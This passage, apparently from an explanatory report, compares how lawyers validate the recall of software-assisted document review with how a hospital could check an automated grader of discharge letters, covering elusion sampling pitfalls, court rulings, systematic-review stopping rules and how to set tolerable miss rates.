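Lawyers face a similar problem when software excludes most of a collection from human review. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), whose blinded procedure was described earlier, requires a sample of 2,000 documents from the excluded pile. If reviewers found no misses in a sample of that size from the 9,000 passed letters, the result would support a detection rate of at least 94%. With the same result in a legal collection, 800,000 excluded documents could still include up to about 1,200 missed ones.

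The order sets no confidence level for recall, the lawyers' term for a detection rate. If the sample shows that the search must continue, the parties repeat the validation "as warranted". The same test applies when people review without software, except that 2,500 of the 3,000 sampled documents come from those they rejected.

Some parties sample only the documents that the software excluded. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery executive who advises plaintiffs, explains why this can overstate recall. In his hypothetical example, reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive, and a sample suggests that the software excluded another 80,000, so recall appears to be 76%. But further samples show that only 225,000 of the 250,000 were responsive and that the reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 others. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000,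 or 37%.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study by the law firm Redgrave that found a similar gap in practice. The study compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. In one, a 24-person team reviewed documents selected by software. A sample of the documents the software had excluded contained nothing responsive, so the software's reported recall was 100%. A blinded expert review of a random sample from the whole collection put the combined recall of the software and the team at 64%, because the team had rejected responsive documents that the software had shown them. The other review, by a generative AI tool, found 88% of the responsive documents.

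A hospital could make the same mistake. If the grader flags 180 of 200 letters with critical errors, its detection rate is 90%. But if doctors then wrongly clear 36 of those 180, the hospital catches only 144 of the 200, or 72%. Re-reading the letters that the grader passed would not reveal the 36, because the grader had flagged them.

American courts have not agreed on how much checking to require. In April 2025, a New Jersey judge in a case on insulin prices settled a dispute over how the company Express Scripts should validate its search (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). According to ACEDS, she rejected sampling only the excluded documents and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* procedure. But Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, report that in July 2026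 a California court refused to make LinkedIn disclose estimates of what its generative AI review had missed. The court wanted evidence of a specific failure, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents. A hospital shouldn't use the California ruling as a model, because a patient has no practical way to show that a letter is wrong before it causes harm.

Researchers who write systematic reviews usually aim higher. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives recall of at least 95% as the general benchmark for software-assisted screening. But of 96 reviews in which software excluded studies without human screening, 57 did not report their stopping rule.

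One common rule is to estimate the number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen show how unreliable this is with an example of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. With an initial sample of 1,000, reviewers would stop too early 48% of the time, and 29% of the time they would overestimate the number of relevant documents so badly that they read everything. The rule would reach the target and save work only in the remaining 23% of cases. Their own test, which samples the unread documents, stopped too early close to the intended 5% of the time in simulations. On real collections, it reduced the screening work by an average of 17%.

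The saving is modest because, as with the letters, people have to read a great many sound documents to guarantee that few bad ones remain. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recommends random samples where a search needs a statistical guarantee, but describes them as prohibitively expensive in many settings.

### How many misses are tolerable?

The calculations require a target detection rate, which statistics alone can't determine because it depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If 200 of 10,000 letters contain a critical error, detecting 95% of them leaves ten among the letters that pass, and detecting 99% leaves two. A hospital might accept ten letters with missing follow-up appointments if it can phone the patients later, but it would not accept ten that double a patient's warfarin dose.

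In the example, the 9,000 passed letters contain 20 critical errors, so doctors would have to read 450 letters for each error they found. At four minutes a letter, that would take 30 hours. Whether the review is worth that time depends on how badly a missed error could hurt someone, how likely a pharmacist or nurse is to catch it later, and what else the doctor would do with those hours.

The hospital may reasonably set different targets for different errors, such as 99% for wrong doses and 90% for missing appointments. The 95% confidence level is also a choice, and a 5% risk of a wrong approval may be too high if that approval could kill patients. The people making these choices should include clinicians who know how each kind of error can harm a patient, and they should decide before they see the grader's results.
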